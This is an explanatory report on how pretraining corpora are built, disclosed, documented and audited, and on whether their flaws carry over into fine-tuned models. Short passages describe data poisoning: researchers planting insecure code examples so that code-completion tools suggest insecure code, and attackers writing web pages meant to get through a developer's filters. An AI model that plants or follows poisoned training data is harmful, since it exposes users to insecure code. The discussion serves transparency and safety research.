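# Undisclosed and unsanitised pretraining data, and what it does to downstream models

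## How pretraining data reaches a fine-tuned model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on the pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its grammar, factual knowledge and ability to write computer code. The developer then trains it on smaller, more selective datasets until it follows instructions and suits a product. Other companies may train it again for their own purposes.

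Developers differ widely in what they disclose about their pretraining data and in what they remove from it. Many release a model but disclose little about the text it was trained on. Anyone who builds on such a model inherits the effects of that text, usually without being able to inspect it.

### From web pages to a corpus

Most developers start from a web crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl, according to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Much of what it collects is spam, boilerplate or repetition, so developers filter the data heavily before training.

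Few of them publish figures for each step, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, does so for its Olmo 3 family of models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the team began with 252.6 billion web documents. They discarded pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were very short or very long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or contained no English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original number. Two thirds of those were exact copies. After the team removed these, along with near-copies and recurring passages, 9.7 billion documents remained.

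The team then decided how much of each kind of text to use, a step called mixing. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, trained many very small models on different mixtures, and used the models' test results to calculate which mixture should work best. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. It was 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, and 6.89% code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

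Mixing also determines how often a model is trained on the same text. The team had 137 billion tokens of GitHub code and put 409 billion into the mix, so the average file, along with any mistakes in it, was included about three times. None of the web filters listed above tests whether a page is accurate or its code is secure. Removing or altering unwanted material before training is called sanitisation, and developers do it in many ways.

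### Predicting the next token

The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce one quantity, the next-token loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and T for the number of tokens. If the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the token that actually came next, that token adds about 0.7 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Each training step takes a new batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss on that batch, and makes those changes.

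The pretraining objective has no term for truth or safety, so a sound function and one with a security hole are both text to predict. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, likewise notes that the objective treats all data as equally good by default. Any preference for better text has to come from how the data is filtered and mixed.

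Text from the first days of training can still affect the final model because the final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of every change made during training. Later text can weaken an earlier effect by pushing the same weights in another direction, but it starts from values that the earlier text helped to set.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether over 40 models that had been trained further after pretraining gave higher probability to passages from later in pretraining. For all but six models, the probability of seeing so regular a pattern by chance was below one in a hundred million. The effect was small, though, and even in models with no further training, the correlation between a passage's place in the pretraining order and its probability was usually between 0.001 and 0.1. Statistical tests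 can therefore detect the order of pretraining data after fine-tuning, but the effect is far from a behaviour that a user would notice.

*Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of models built for studying training, found that a passage's place in the training order had little effect on whether a model could recite it word for word.

### What comes after pretraining

Each phase after pretraining starts from the weights produced by the previous phase. Many developers first add midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised text such as code and mathematics. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and was followed by a short stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not dependably answer questions or follow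 instructions.

Post-training covers everything that turns the base model into a usable product. Ettinger and colleagues used three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, such as those a program can verify.

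The later training stages use far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for the two middle stages and 45 billion for post-training, so post-training used under 1% as many tokens as pretraining. But token counts are a poor guide to influence, because later text tends to affect the model more per token and post-training directly targets the behaviour that users see.

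Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. Several studies covered in the *Foundational Challenges* survey describe it as a thin wrapper around abilities the model already had, while another found that it sometimes adds new ones. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) reports that safety-trained models drifted back towards their pretrained behaviour when fine-tuned further, a tendency it calls "elasticity".

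The drift back is incomplete. For *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers tuned a model on film reviews, then trained it in the opposite direction until its behavioural score returned to its starting value. The model still gave the reviews a higher probability than the untouched model did, and the difference grew with the amount of initial tuning. Fine-tuning, like pretraining, therefore leaves traces that a behavioural score can miss.

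### One company and its downloaded model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often for a single task. The downstream task is the use someone adapts the model for. A payments company, for example, might want a code completion tool that suggests the next few lines as its programmers type. It would rather not send its code to an outside provider, so it picks an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run. It gives up little by doing so. In early December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

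The company fine-tunes the model on its own code, perhaps 50 million tokens. If the pretraining corpus was the size of Olmo 3's, that is one token for about every 119,000 in pretraining. The model learns the company's function names and formatting, but it also occasionally suggests an outdated encryption method that appears nowhere in the company's code.

If the pretraining data caused that suggestion, this is a case of inheritance, meaning that a behaviour caused by pretraining data persists in the fine-tuned model. Such a cause is possible in principle. The review *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) recounts how Schuster and colleagues made code-completion systems suggest insecure code by adding insecure examples to their training data. But seeing the bad suggestion doesn't establish that the pretraining data caused it or that the behaviour persisted through fine-tuning. The clean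 test would be to pretrain a second model without the outdated examples, fine-tune it in exactly the same way and compare the two.

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, put the harmful version of the idea into a formula:

CI = g(D_down, f(D_up, M, A_up), A_down)

The inner function f describes pretraining, which combines the corpus D_up, the model M and a training method A_up. The outer function g gives the harm once somebody adapts the model with their own data D_down and method A_down. This notation can't be used to predict quantities, but it shows that the harm depends on both rounds of training. A flaw in the pretraining corpus may therefore surface in the payments company's tool and never in a translation service built on the same model.

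To trace the encryption problem, the company turns to the model's technical report, which probably gives the size of the corpus. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 open-weight releases or groups of releases against fixed criteria. Corpus size was adequately documented for 23, the methods of acquiring the data for five, and the breakdown by subject area for none. They gave no credit for partial answers, so even a count of zero doesn't rule out some useful information. The report on *CWM* (2025), an open-weight research model for code, is typical of such partial disclosure. It describes general pretraining on 8 trillion tokens from "mostly English sources", about 30% of them code. That is about 2.4 trillion tokens of code, but these figures don't show how many of those tokens involve outdated encryption.

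| What the company wants to know | With the weights and a typical report | With the corpus as well |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the developer used | Usually yes | Yes |
| Which websites and code repositories it came from | Broad categories at best | Yes, if the files keep their source labels |
| Whether a particular file is in it | An estimate, from the probabilities the model gives to the file's text | Yes, by searching |
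| How many samples use the outdated encryption method | No | Yes, if someone can describe the pattern to search for |
| Whether the tool would do better without those samples | No | Only by training another model without them |

The work in the last row is expensive even for researchers who have everything it requires. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their larger model takes about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at market prices, though researchers could answer some questions for less with a smaller model.

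The company also has to trust that the report is accurate. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one its documentation named. They could discover this because the data were public.

### Convention, law and habit

No professional convention required the model's developer to tell the company more. A convention is a practice that developers expect of each other, and anyone who departs from it owes the others an explanation. It differs from a law, which applies whether or not competitors comply and whose breach a public authority can punish, and from a habit, which a single firm can drop at any time.

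Meta's Llama reports illustrate disclosure as a habit rather than a convention. The first report named its data sources and each one's share of the training mix, but Ul Islam and Zaman found that later reports gave broader descriptions and no equivalent list. Reporting corpus size is closer to a convention, since 37 of the 41 entries in their full sample, which includes fully open models, documented it adequately. But frequency alone does not show that developers expect it of one another.

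Elsewhere, practice varies. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and related papers and counted eight different strategies for removing harmful material. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (Longpre, Biderman and colleagues, 2024) described data documentation as "diversely formatted, often terse". One of many proposals, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), asks developers to share their filtering code and state the values that guided their choices. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

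### The argument about withheld data

The case against withholding a corpus joins claims about training to claims about testing. Step by step, it runs:

1. **Pretraining data shape a model's behaviour.** Longpre and colleagues call these data the fundamental ingredient of a model, the source of its "capabilities and flaws". The premise does not require bad text always to produce bad behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites evidence that harmful text in pretraining sometimes makes the resulting system less safe and sometimes safer.

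2. **Some of these effects survive fine-tuning.** Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, went further and wrote that a model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". The argument needs only some of them to be.

3. **Tests of the finished model do not reliably reveal the surviving effects.** A tester sees the model's responses to the inputs that the tester thought of trying. The *Foundational Challenges* survey raises a parallel worry about safety training, which can act on an undesirable capability only if somebody already knows it is there.

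4. **An outsider with the corpus could find the problems.** In *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), researchers suggested that letting others query the pretraining data could guard against corrupted evaluations, in which a model has already met the test questions. Much here turns on tools, since nobody can read trillions of words.

Therefore, a developer that withholds its corpus leaves problems in its models that outsiders cannot find.

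The conclusion applies to outsiders, such as academic researchers, regulators, and customers like the payments company. The developer has the corpus and may find the problem itself. The conclusion also doesn't directly imply that every corpus should be public. Developers may fear copyright claims or losing a competitive advantage, and a developer could show its data to a few auditors in confidence.

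All four premises must also be true of the same problem. A bias that survives fine-tuning is no reason to open the corpus to inspection if any ordinary test would reveal it, and nor is a hidden flaw that searching the text wouldn't uncover. If the payments company could catch all the outdated encryption calls with a routine code scanner, it would have little need to know where the model learned them.

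## What developers release and what they withhold

An outsider can search a pretraining corpus for problems only as far as its developer's disclosures allow. Developers release anything from the whole text to nothing, and most models fit one of five levels of disclosure. The last column of the table shows what each level means for the payments company's question about outdated encryption.

| Degree of disclosure | Example | What the developer published about the corpus | Could the company search for outdated encryption? |
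|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | Apertus 1.5, 2026 | A download link, version and licence for every dataset | Yes |
| Rebuildable recipe | Soofi S, 2026 | Every source, its share and its number of repeats, with scripts for assembling the mix | Yes, after rebuilding the code datasets |
| Named sources with proportions | Llama 1, 2023 | Seven sources, including GitHub at 4.5% | Only in other copies of the same sources |
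| Broad description | Llama 2, 2023 | A new mix of publicly available sources | No |
| Nothing | Mistral Medium 3, 2025 | No details that earned credit in the main transparency index | No |

Apertus is a family of models from Swiss public universities and their national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) links to every dataset used in training. Soofi S, a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium, is nearly as open. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists even the sources that the developers considered and dropped. They withhold one source, a licensed archive of 916 German newspapers and trade journals, which made up 1.3% of the mix in the main training phase. They estimate that others can rebuild about 99% of the data.

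A rebuilt corpus would still not exactly match the data Soofi S was trained on. The main training phase used about 20 trillion tokens from a pool of roughly 23 trillion, so a rebuilt pool would include text that the model was not trained on. Whether Soofi S counts as open source depends on the definition. The Open Source Initiative accepts data that a developer documents but cannot share, while a stricter European proposal requires every token to be redistributable.

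At the other extreme, Mistral sells access to Mistral Medium 3 without releasing its weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave the model no credit on any of 34 indicators about the data, labour, computing power and methods used to build it.

### What weights and source names leave out

Releasing a model's weights does not raise its position in this table. The downloaded files contain the parameter values and the settings needed to run the model, but they do not list the training documents. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of the models that Wan and colleagues assessed. Each company met only one of the five indicators for the properties of training data, by disclosing the size of its corpus.

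Readers learn little more from the name "Common Crawl". Olmo 3's filters kept under 4% of its starting web documents, and another developer's filters could keep a very different selection. Llama 1 took 67% of its mix from Common Crawl and another 15% from C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl, so two sets of filters determined what was in 82% of the mix.

The name "Common Crawl" can cover very different kinds of text, as the training data for Soofi S shows. Droste and colleagues took most of their web text from Nemotron-CC, a set of datasets that the chipmaker NVIDIA made from Common Crawl and sorted by quality. They trained on the best pages several times and left out the medium tier. They also used paraphrases and question-and-answer versions of good pages, both written by language models, so some of the text derived from Common Crawl appears on no web page. Their largest source of code was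 428 billion tokens recovered from Common Crawl pages, which they used three times.

### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers started in 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators covered what goes into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote a report on their flagship model, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with an AI agent helping to search. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

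The mean score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies did worst on the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points. Eight of the 13 companies earned none.

The fall in the mean exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers had made many indicators stricter, and only nine of the 100 stayed the same. They also assessed four companies for the first time, and these scored between 14 and 32. The published changes for the nine companies in both editions average a fall of only five or six points, so about two thirds of the headline drop came from the change in which companies the Index covered. Among those nine, IBM rose by 31 points and Mistral fell by 37.

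Cases where a developer stopped disclosing something are better evidence of a decline. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave the size of its corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta had published detailed reports on earlier Llama models but released no technical report for Llama 4.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any credit. Mistral wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025, which may partly explain its zero. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No 2026 edition had appeared by early December.

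### Disclosure lost between versions

Ul Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing indicators by scoring every release on the same 24 indicators from the 2025 Index, all relevant to pretraining. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families. ChatGPT extracted evidence and proposed scores, and both authors then checked every score against the sources. The second author worked from the first author's records, so the two checks were not independent.

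The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.07. No open-weight release scored above 10, and no fully open release scored below 14. Part of this gap is a matter of definition, because releasing code and data earns a model points and also puts it in the fully open group.

Ten families had more than one release, giving 24 comparisons between a release and its successor. Scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but the Olmo 3 team gained credit for breaking down its data by subject area and lost the credit Olmo 2 had received for reporting the computation used in training, among other changes.

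The Llama family shows how a score can recover while information about the data's origins does not.

| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, out of 24 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| How Meta acquired the data, out of 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| How Meta processed the data, out of 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| What Meta disclosed about the mix | Seven named sources and their shares | Publicly available sources | 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual |

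Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 mainly because Meta again explained how it filtered and cleaned its data. Meta also reported the hardware it used. But the payments company could learn only that 17% of the data mix was code, not what share of it came from GitHub.

Ul Islam and Zaman do not infer a motive from such losses. They assessed all the documents as they stood in 2026, which also gave older releases more time to accumulate documentation. They counted an older document towards a newer model only if the developer had stated that it still applied.

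No release earned credit for external data access, which requires the developer to name a financially independent party with direct access to the data. Olmo 3 also scored zero, so offering the data for public download evidently did not meet this requirement. No release earned credit for reporting train-test overlap (test material in the training data) either. This requires overlap figures for every capability evaluation, and Meta had published them for only some of Llama 3.1's evaluations.

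Even developers who release a corpus may not describe it fully. The developers of all 14 fully open releases gave enough information for others to obtain the data, but none adequately reported how much of the text was in each language. Outsiders could work this out from the corpus, but the developers could have reported it in a datasheet, a structured description of a dataset.

### Corpora that anyone can download

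Ettinger and colleagues released Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, along with their code, training logs and intermediate versions of the models. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the larger model's data for all three stages before post-training. Much of the web text in Dolma 3 has no explicit licence for reuse.

Kandpal and colleagues took a stricter approach to licensing with the Common Pile, released in 2025. It contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under open licences. People sometimes repost other people's work under licences they have no right to grant, so a licence label alone was not enough to include a text. Models trained on the Common Pile performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size and training budget, which were released in 2023.

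The first version of Apertus, from 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the team trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion further tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion, adding images and audio. For Apertus, Xu and colleagues leave out websites that refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file in which owners state what automated visitors may collect. They apply these refusals retroactively, so if an owner opts out this year, they also remove copies of the owner's pages from earlier crawls.

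Developers can apply opt-outs by website only if a dataset records the page that each item came from. MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, does. Xu and colleagues removed websites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2% of the collection. Keeping only websites listed in an existing database of robots.txt files would have discarded about 96%. Some other image datasets record only the server that hosts each picture, and the team noted that it could not apply opt-outs by website to those.

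The team also checked the licence of each dataset separately, because a collection of medical images can carry one overall licence while containing datasets with stricter terms. The team excluded material restricted to research or non-commercial use, and "share-alike" material, whose licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms.

The team also removed personal information from the text and trained the model with "Goldfish loss", which leaves a random subset of tokens out of the next-token loss. The model is not trained to predict those tokens, so it is less likely to memorise a long passage word for word.

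Finally, the team added only sources that improved the results of a small test model. It trained the model for 40,000 steps on ordinary web text and then for 10,000 on better text, with the candidate source making up 30% of that last stage. Specialised sources, such as legal text, had to help in their own field without clearly harming general performance.

Some newer projects disclose how they trained a model and release versions from different stages of training. The chipmaker AMD, for example, published the data mixtures and training code for its Instella-MoE model, along with a version of the model from every major stage, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

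Apertus 1.5 and Soofi S both trained on Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1, a collection that NVIDIA drew from public code repositories. It supplied 15.1% of the text-only data in the third stage of Apertus's added pretraining. If the collection contains outdated encryption, both models may have learned from it. Anyone investigating either model could check by searching the dataset.

### The case for withholding

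The scientific case for release is that it lets others reproduce a result and look for its causes. The Allen Institute for AI argues in *Open by design* (2026) that researchers without weights, data and methods are "left studying a black box". The arguments for withholding concern copyright, trade secrets, personal data, hazardous material and attackers.

Publishing a corpus carries an immediate financial risk because it gives potential copyright plaintiffs a list of the works that the developer copied. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Posting the text also creates new copies, which may be unlawful even where training on the text was lawful. Wan and colleagues accept that litigation discourages disclosure.

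But a developer can describe a source without reposting it. Droste and colleagues report the size and share of their licensed newspaper archive while keeping the articles private. The risk of lawsuits explains why developers stay silent, but it is less convincing as a justification, since authors may have a legitimate claim to know how others used their work. Developers can avoid much of the risk by using text they may lawfully share, although this narrows their choice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability.

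The trade-secret argument is strongest for the recipe, meaning the choice and mixing of data. Droste and colleagues reused NVIDIA's published model architecture unchanged to isolate the effect of their own data. When competitors can share a design, the recipe becomes a larger part of any advantage. A rival that copied a finished recipe would also avoid paying for the experiments behind it. Google told the Index researchers that disclosing the amount of training computation, alongside other details, could help competitors work out its approach. xAI has challenged a Californian disclosure law in court using a trade-secret argument.

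IBM is a partial counterexample, because it earned all 34 points for what goes into a model and still sells its models to businesses. But its customers may reward such openness, and a company competing to build the most capable model could lose more by revealing its methods. Several of the most open developers don't depend on selling access to a model. Public institutions built Apertus, public money paid for Soofi S, and AMD and NVIDIA sell chips.

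Disclosing what a corpus contains raises different concerns from disclosing how the developer weighted its sources. The payments company could find out whether a corpus contains outdated encryption without learning the weight of every source. Developers do not make this distinction when they give blanket refusals. Anthropic, for example, gave the same explanation about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators.

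A public corpus of web text makes it easier to search for personal data, such as names, addresses and remarks that people later regret. Collecting this text in one place can add to the harm, even if the original pages were already public. If someone asks for a passage to be deleted, the developer cannot remove it from copies that others have downloaded.

Developers can remove personal details before release, as the Apertus team tried to do, but automated filters miss some. Withholding the corpus does not fully protect people either. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Ul Islam and Zaman, recovered training text, including personal information, from a model's outputs.

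A corpus may also contain malicious code, illegal images or instructions for making weapons. Releasing the corpus would put this material in one searchable collection, and publishing a list of removed documents could direct readers to the worst of it. Release adds less danger for text that is already easy to find online. The concern is greater for private or licensed material and for images that are illegal to distribute.

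A developer has to find those parts before it can withhold them and release the rest. Xu and colleagues blocked some web addresses to protect their computing centre's network, but they warn that this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. Beyond that, they relied on the dataset publishers' own filtering for images and audio.

Google also cited data poisoning, in which someone places text in a training corpus to change what the trained model does. An attacker who knows which websites a developer uses and how its filters work can write pages that are likely to get through. But attackers can already guess that Wikipedia, GitHub and Common Crawl are likely sources, and publishing a corpus after training doesn't help them alter that model. It could help them poison later models if the developer keeps using the same sources and filters. Publication would also let outsiders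 look for text that attackers had already planted.

All five concerns are less serious for confidential inspection. IBM earned credit in the 2025 Index for giving a third party direct access to its data. With this kind of access, the payments company would depend on the inspectors being competent and thinking to search for outdated encryption.

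## Data documentation formats and what corpus audits found

Data documentation is a structured written account of where a dataset came from, what it contains and how its creators processed it. A developer can document a corpus without releasing it for outsiders to inspect. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, recommend publishing the documentation wherever possible, even if the data must stay private. Developers also release corpora without documenting them fully. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, observed that developers introducing large web corpora typically explained how they had made them without describing the contents.

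A model card is a similar document that covers a model's training, test results, intended uses and limitations. It may name the pretraining corpus without describing it.

### The main formats

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their version for datasets has over fifty questions in seven groups:

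| Group | Examples of what the creators should explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset and who paid for it |
| Composition | What each item represents, and any errors, duplicates, or confidential or offensive material |
| Collection | How and when they gathered the data, and whether the people concerned consented |
| Preprocessing | What they cleaned or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
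| Uses | Which tasks the dataset suits and which it doesn't |
| Distribution | Who may have the dataset, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to older versions |

Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets by hand, ideally starting before they collect any data, because answering the questions may lead them to change their plans. They warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. If the creators of a code corpus never noticed the outdated encryption in it, they will not mention it in the datasheet. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the standard datasheet, but somebody would still have to examine the code to answer them.

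*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed data statements, a format specifically for language data, because a system trained on one group's language may work badly for another group. A data statement covers the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, the setting in which people spoke or wrote, and the age, gender, ethnicity and native language of the speakers and of anyone who labelled the data. Each paper that uses the dataset includes a summary of 60 to 100 words.

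Bender and Friedman conceded that precise details about speakers may be unavailable for web text. The third version of the format, from 2024, has 17 elements and includes an instruction for writers to state what they do not know. This is more useful than leaving a blank, which could also mean that the developer knows the answer and has left it out.

Data cards are shorter than datasheets. Gebru and colleagues describe the card Google released with its Open Images dataset as a lightweight datasheet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies data cards as documentation for teams.

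All three formats are prose, which software cannot easily process. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a machine-readable alternative with four layers. The first gives general facts such as the dataset's name, version and licence, and the second lists its files. The third describes how the files are organised into records, and the fourth defines what the records mean, such as which are for training and which for testing. Training software can load the dataset directly from this description. An optional "responsible AI" extension covers topics closer to those in a datasheet, such as how people labelled the data.

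Version 1.1 of Croissant, which an industry consortium maintains, added a way to record provenance (MLCommons, 2026). Each dataset, file or single record can now link to its source and to the processing steps that produced it. If a developer published these links for its code data, the payments company could trace a suspicious sample back to the repository it came from.

### Documentation debt

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, criticised the field for running up "documentation debt" by assembling undocumented corpora that were becoming too large to document afterwards. It recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as could be documented within that budget.

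In 2020, the research group EleutherAI built the Pile, an open corpus of 825 gibibytes from 22 sources. The group's *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) acknowledges that it would be impractical to check systematically that every text is what it purports to be, and invites researchers to report what they find.

Developers can document only some features of a dataset years after building it. They can still use software to count duplicates, websites or email addresses, but not to find out why someone chose a filter or whether writers agreed to the use of their work. They can recover text that a filter deleted only if someone kept the original data.

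The formats also fit pretraining corpora poorly. Elazar and colleagues point out that many of the questions, such as whether each item has a label, suit smaller datasets made for a particular task, and they call for documentation designed for large corpora. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, had suggested three levels of documentation: the metadata, such as the websites the text came from; the text itself; and the text that the filters removed.

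### Audits from 2021 to 2023

Dodge and colleagues tested their scheme on C4, the filtered copy of Common Crawl that Meta later used for Llama 1. C4 comes from a single crawl in April 2019 and contains 365 million documents. The findings are dated, because developers have moved to newer corpora, but they showed how much a description of the filters can leave out.

Google's patent search supplied more text to C4 than any other website. Over a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so machine translation probably produced some of the text. Older patents also contained scanning errors. US military websites were an unexpected source, but their 33.9 million tokens made up only about 0.02% of the corpus. In a sample of pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4% as many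 pages as the United States.

One of C4's filters discarded every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. To see what the filter had removed, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the filter. They used software trained on 60 million tweets to estimate which variety of English each document used. The filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents that remained.

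These shares depend on software built for tweets, which would overstate the gap if it relied partly on words that are also on the blocklist. But other evidence also suggests that the filter was crude. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small hand check, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including pages about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The rest were the kind of text the filter was meant to catch.

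C4 is in English, and corpora in other languages were worse. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check samples of up to 100 lines from 205 language-specific corpora in five multilingual datasets. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences. Many corpora also had wrong or ambiguous language codes, so a developer could list a language as covered without having usable text in it.

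The errors were concentrated in the smaller languages, which the researchers had deliberately favoured. In mC4, the multilingual version of C4, 16% of lines were in the wrong language when all languages were weighted equally, but only 2.3% when larger languages were given more weight. A developer that reports only an overall error rate can therefore hide a serious problem in a small language. Even people who did not speak the language well could easily spot the problems, so the developers could have caught many of them before release.

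Elazar and colleagues made corpora easier to compare by building tools to count and search text. They ran the tools on ten English-language corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open attempt to reproduce the Llama 1 data, and over 60% of those in the Pile were exact duplicates. The Pile's creators had deliberately included some sources several times, which partly explains its duplicates. C4 had no exact duplicates, but it had large groups of pages generated from templates, such as a phone directory with one page per number.

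They also estimated how much personal data each corpus contained:

| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| mC4, English part | 201 million | 4 billion | 97.8 million |
| OSCAR | 62.8 million | 107 million | 3.2 million |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 70.2 million | 1.1 million |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 38 million | 4 million |
| C4 | 7.6 million | 19.7 million | 0.8 million |

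The software searched for patterns of characters, and the researchers checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In mC4, 92% of the email matches were real addresses, compared with 66% of the phone number matches and 44% of the IP address matches, so the email estimates are the most reliable.

Toxic language was harder to measure. Depending on the corpus, a trained classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, while a taxonomy of toxic language flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. Readers can therefore learn little from a single toxicity figure if the developer doesn't report the method. The counts still helped the Allen Institute for AI find bugs in the deduplication of Dolma, a forerunner of the corpus behind Olmo 3.

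Licence labels can also be wrong, so a machine-readable licence field helps only if someone has checked its contents. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning. It found that over 70% of licences on popular hosting sites were missing and that error rates exceeded 50%.

### Audits in 2026

Newer corpora have better filters, but auditors still find large defects. FineWeb2 applies a single filtering recipe to more than a thousand languages. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language model search and counting tools and asked it to find systematic defects in FineWeb2's 26.5 million Slovak documents, without specifying what kinds to look for.

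Three runs of the model, at less than $3 each, all found the same content farm, a network of machine-generated pages on free hosting services. The farm accounted for 1,408,437 documents, which was 5.32% of the documents in the Slovak corpus and 12.3% of the corpus's words. A native speaker then labelled documents without knowing where they came from, and judged 74% of 19 documents from the farm defective, compared with 8% of 25 random documents. The speaker's labels supported six of the model's seven findings. They did not support the seventh, a set of supposedly machine-translated pages, where only 7% of the sample was judged defective.

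A simpler method found more defects for less than half the cost. The researchers selected documents whose language the filtering software had identified with low confidence and had the same model read them. But the model with tools also measured how common each defect was and wrote a rule for finding it again. Together, the seven rules take 0.7 seconds to run on the whole corpus because they use information already published about each document, such as its web address and estimated language. A developer could therefore repeat them on every new crawl.

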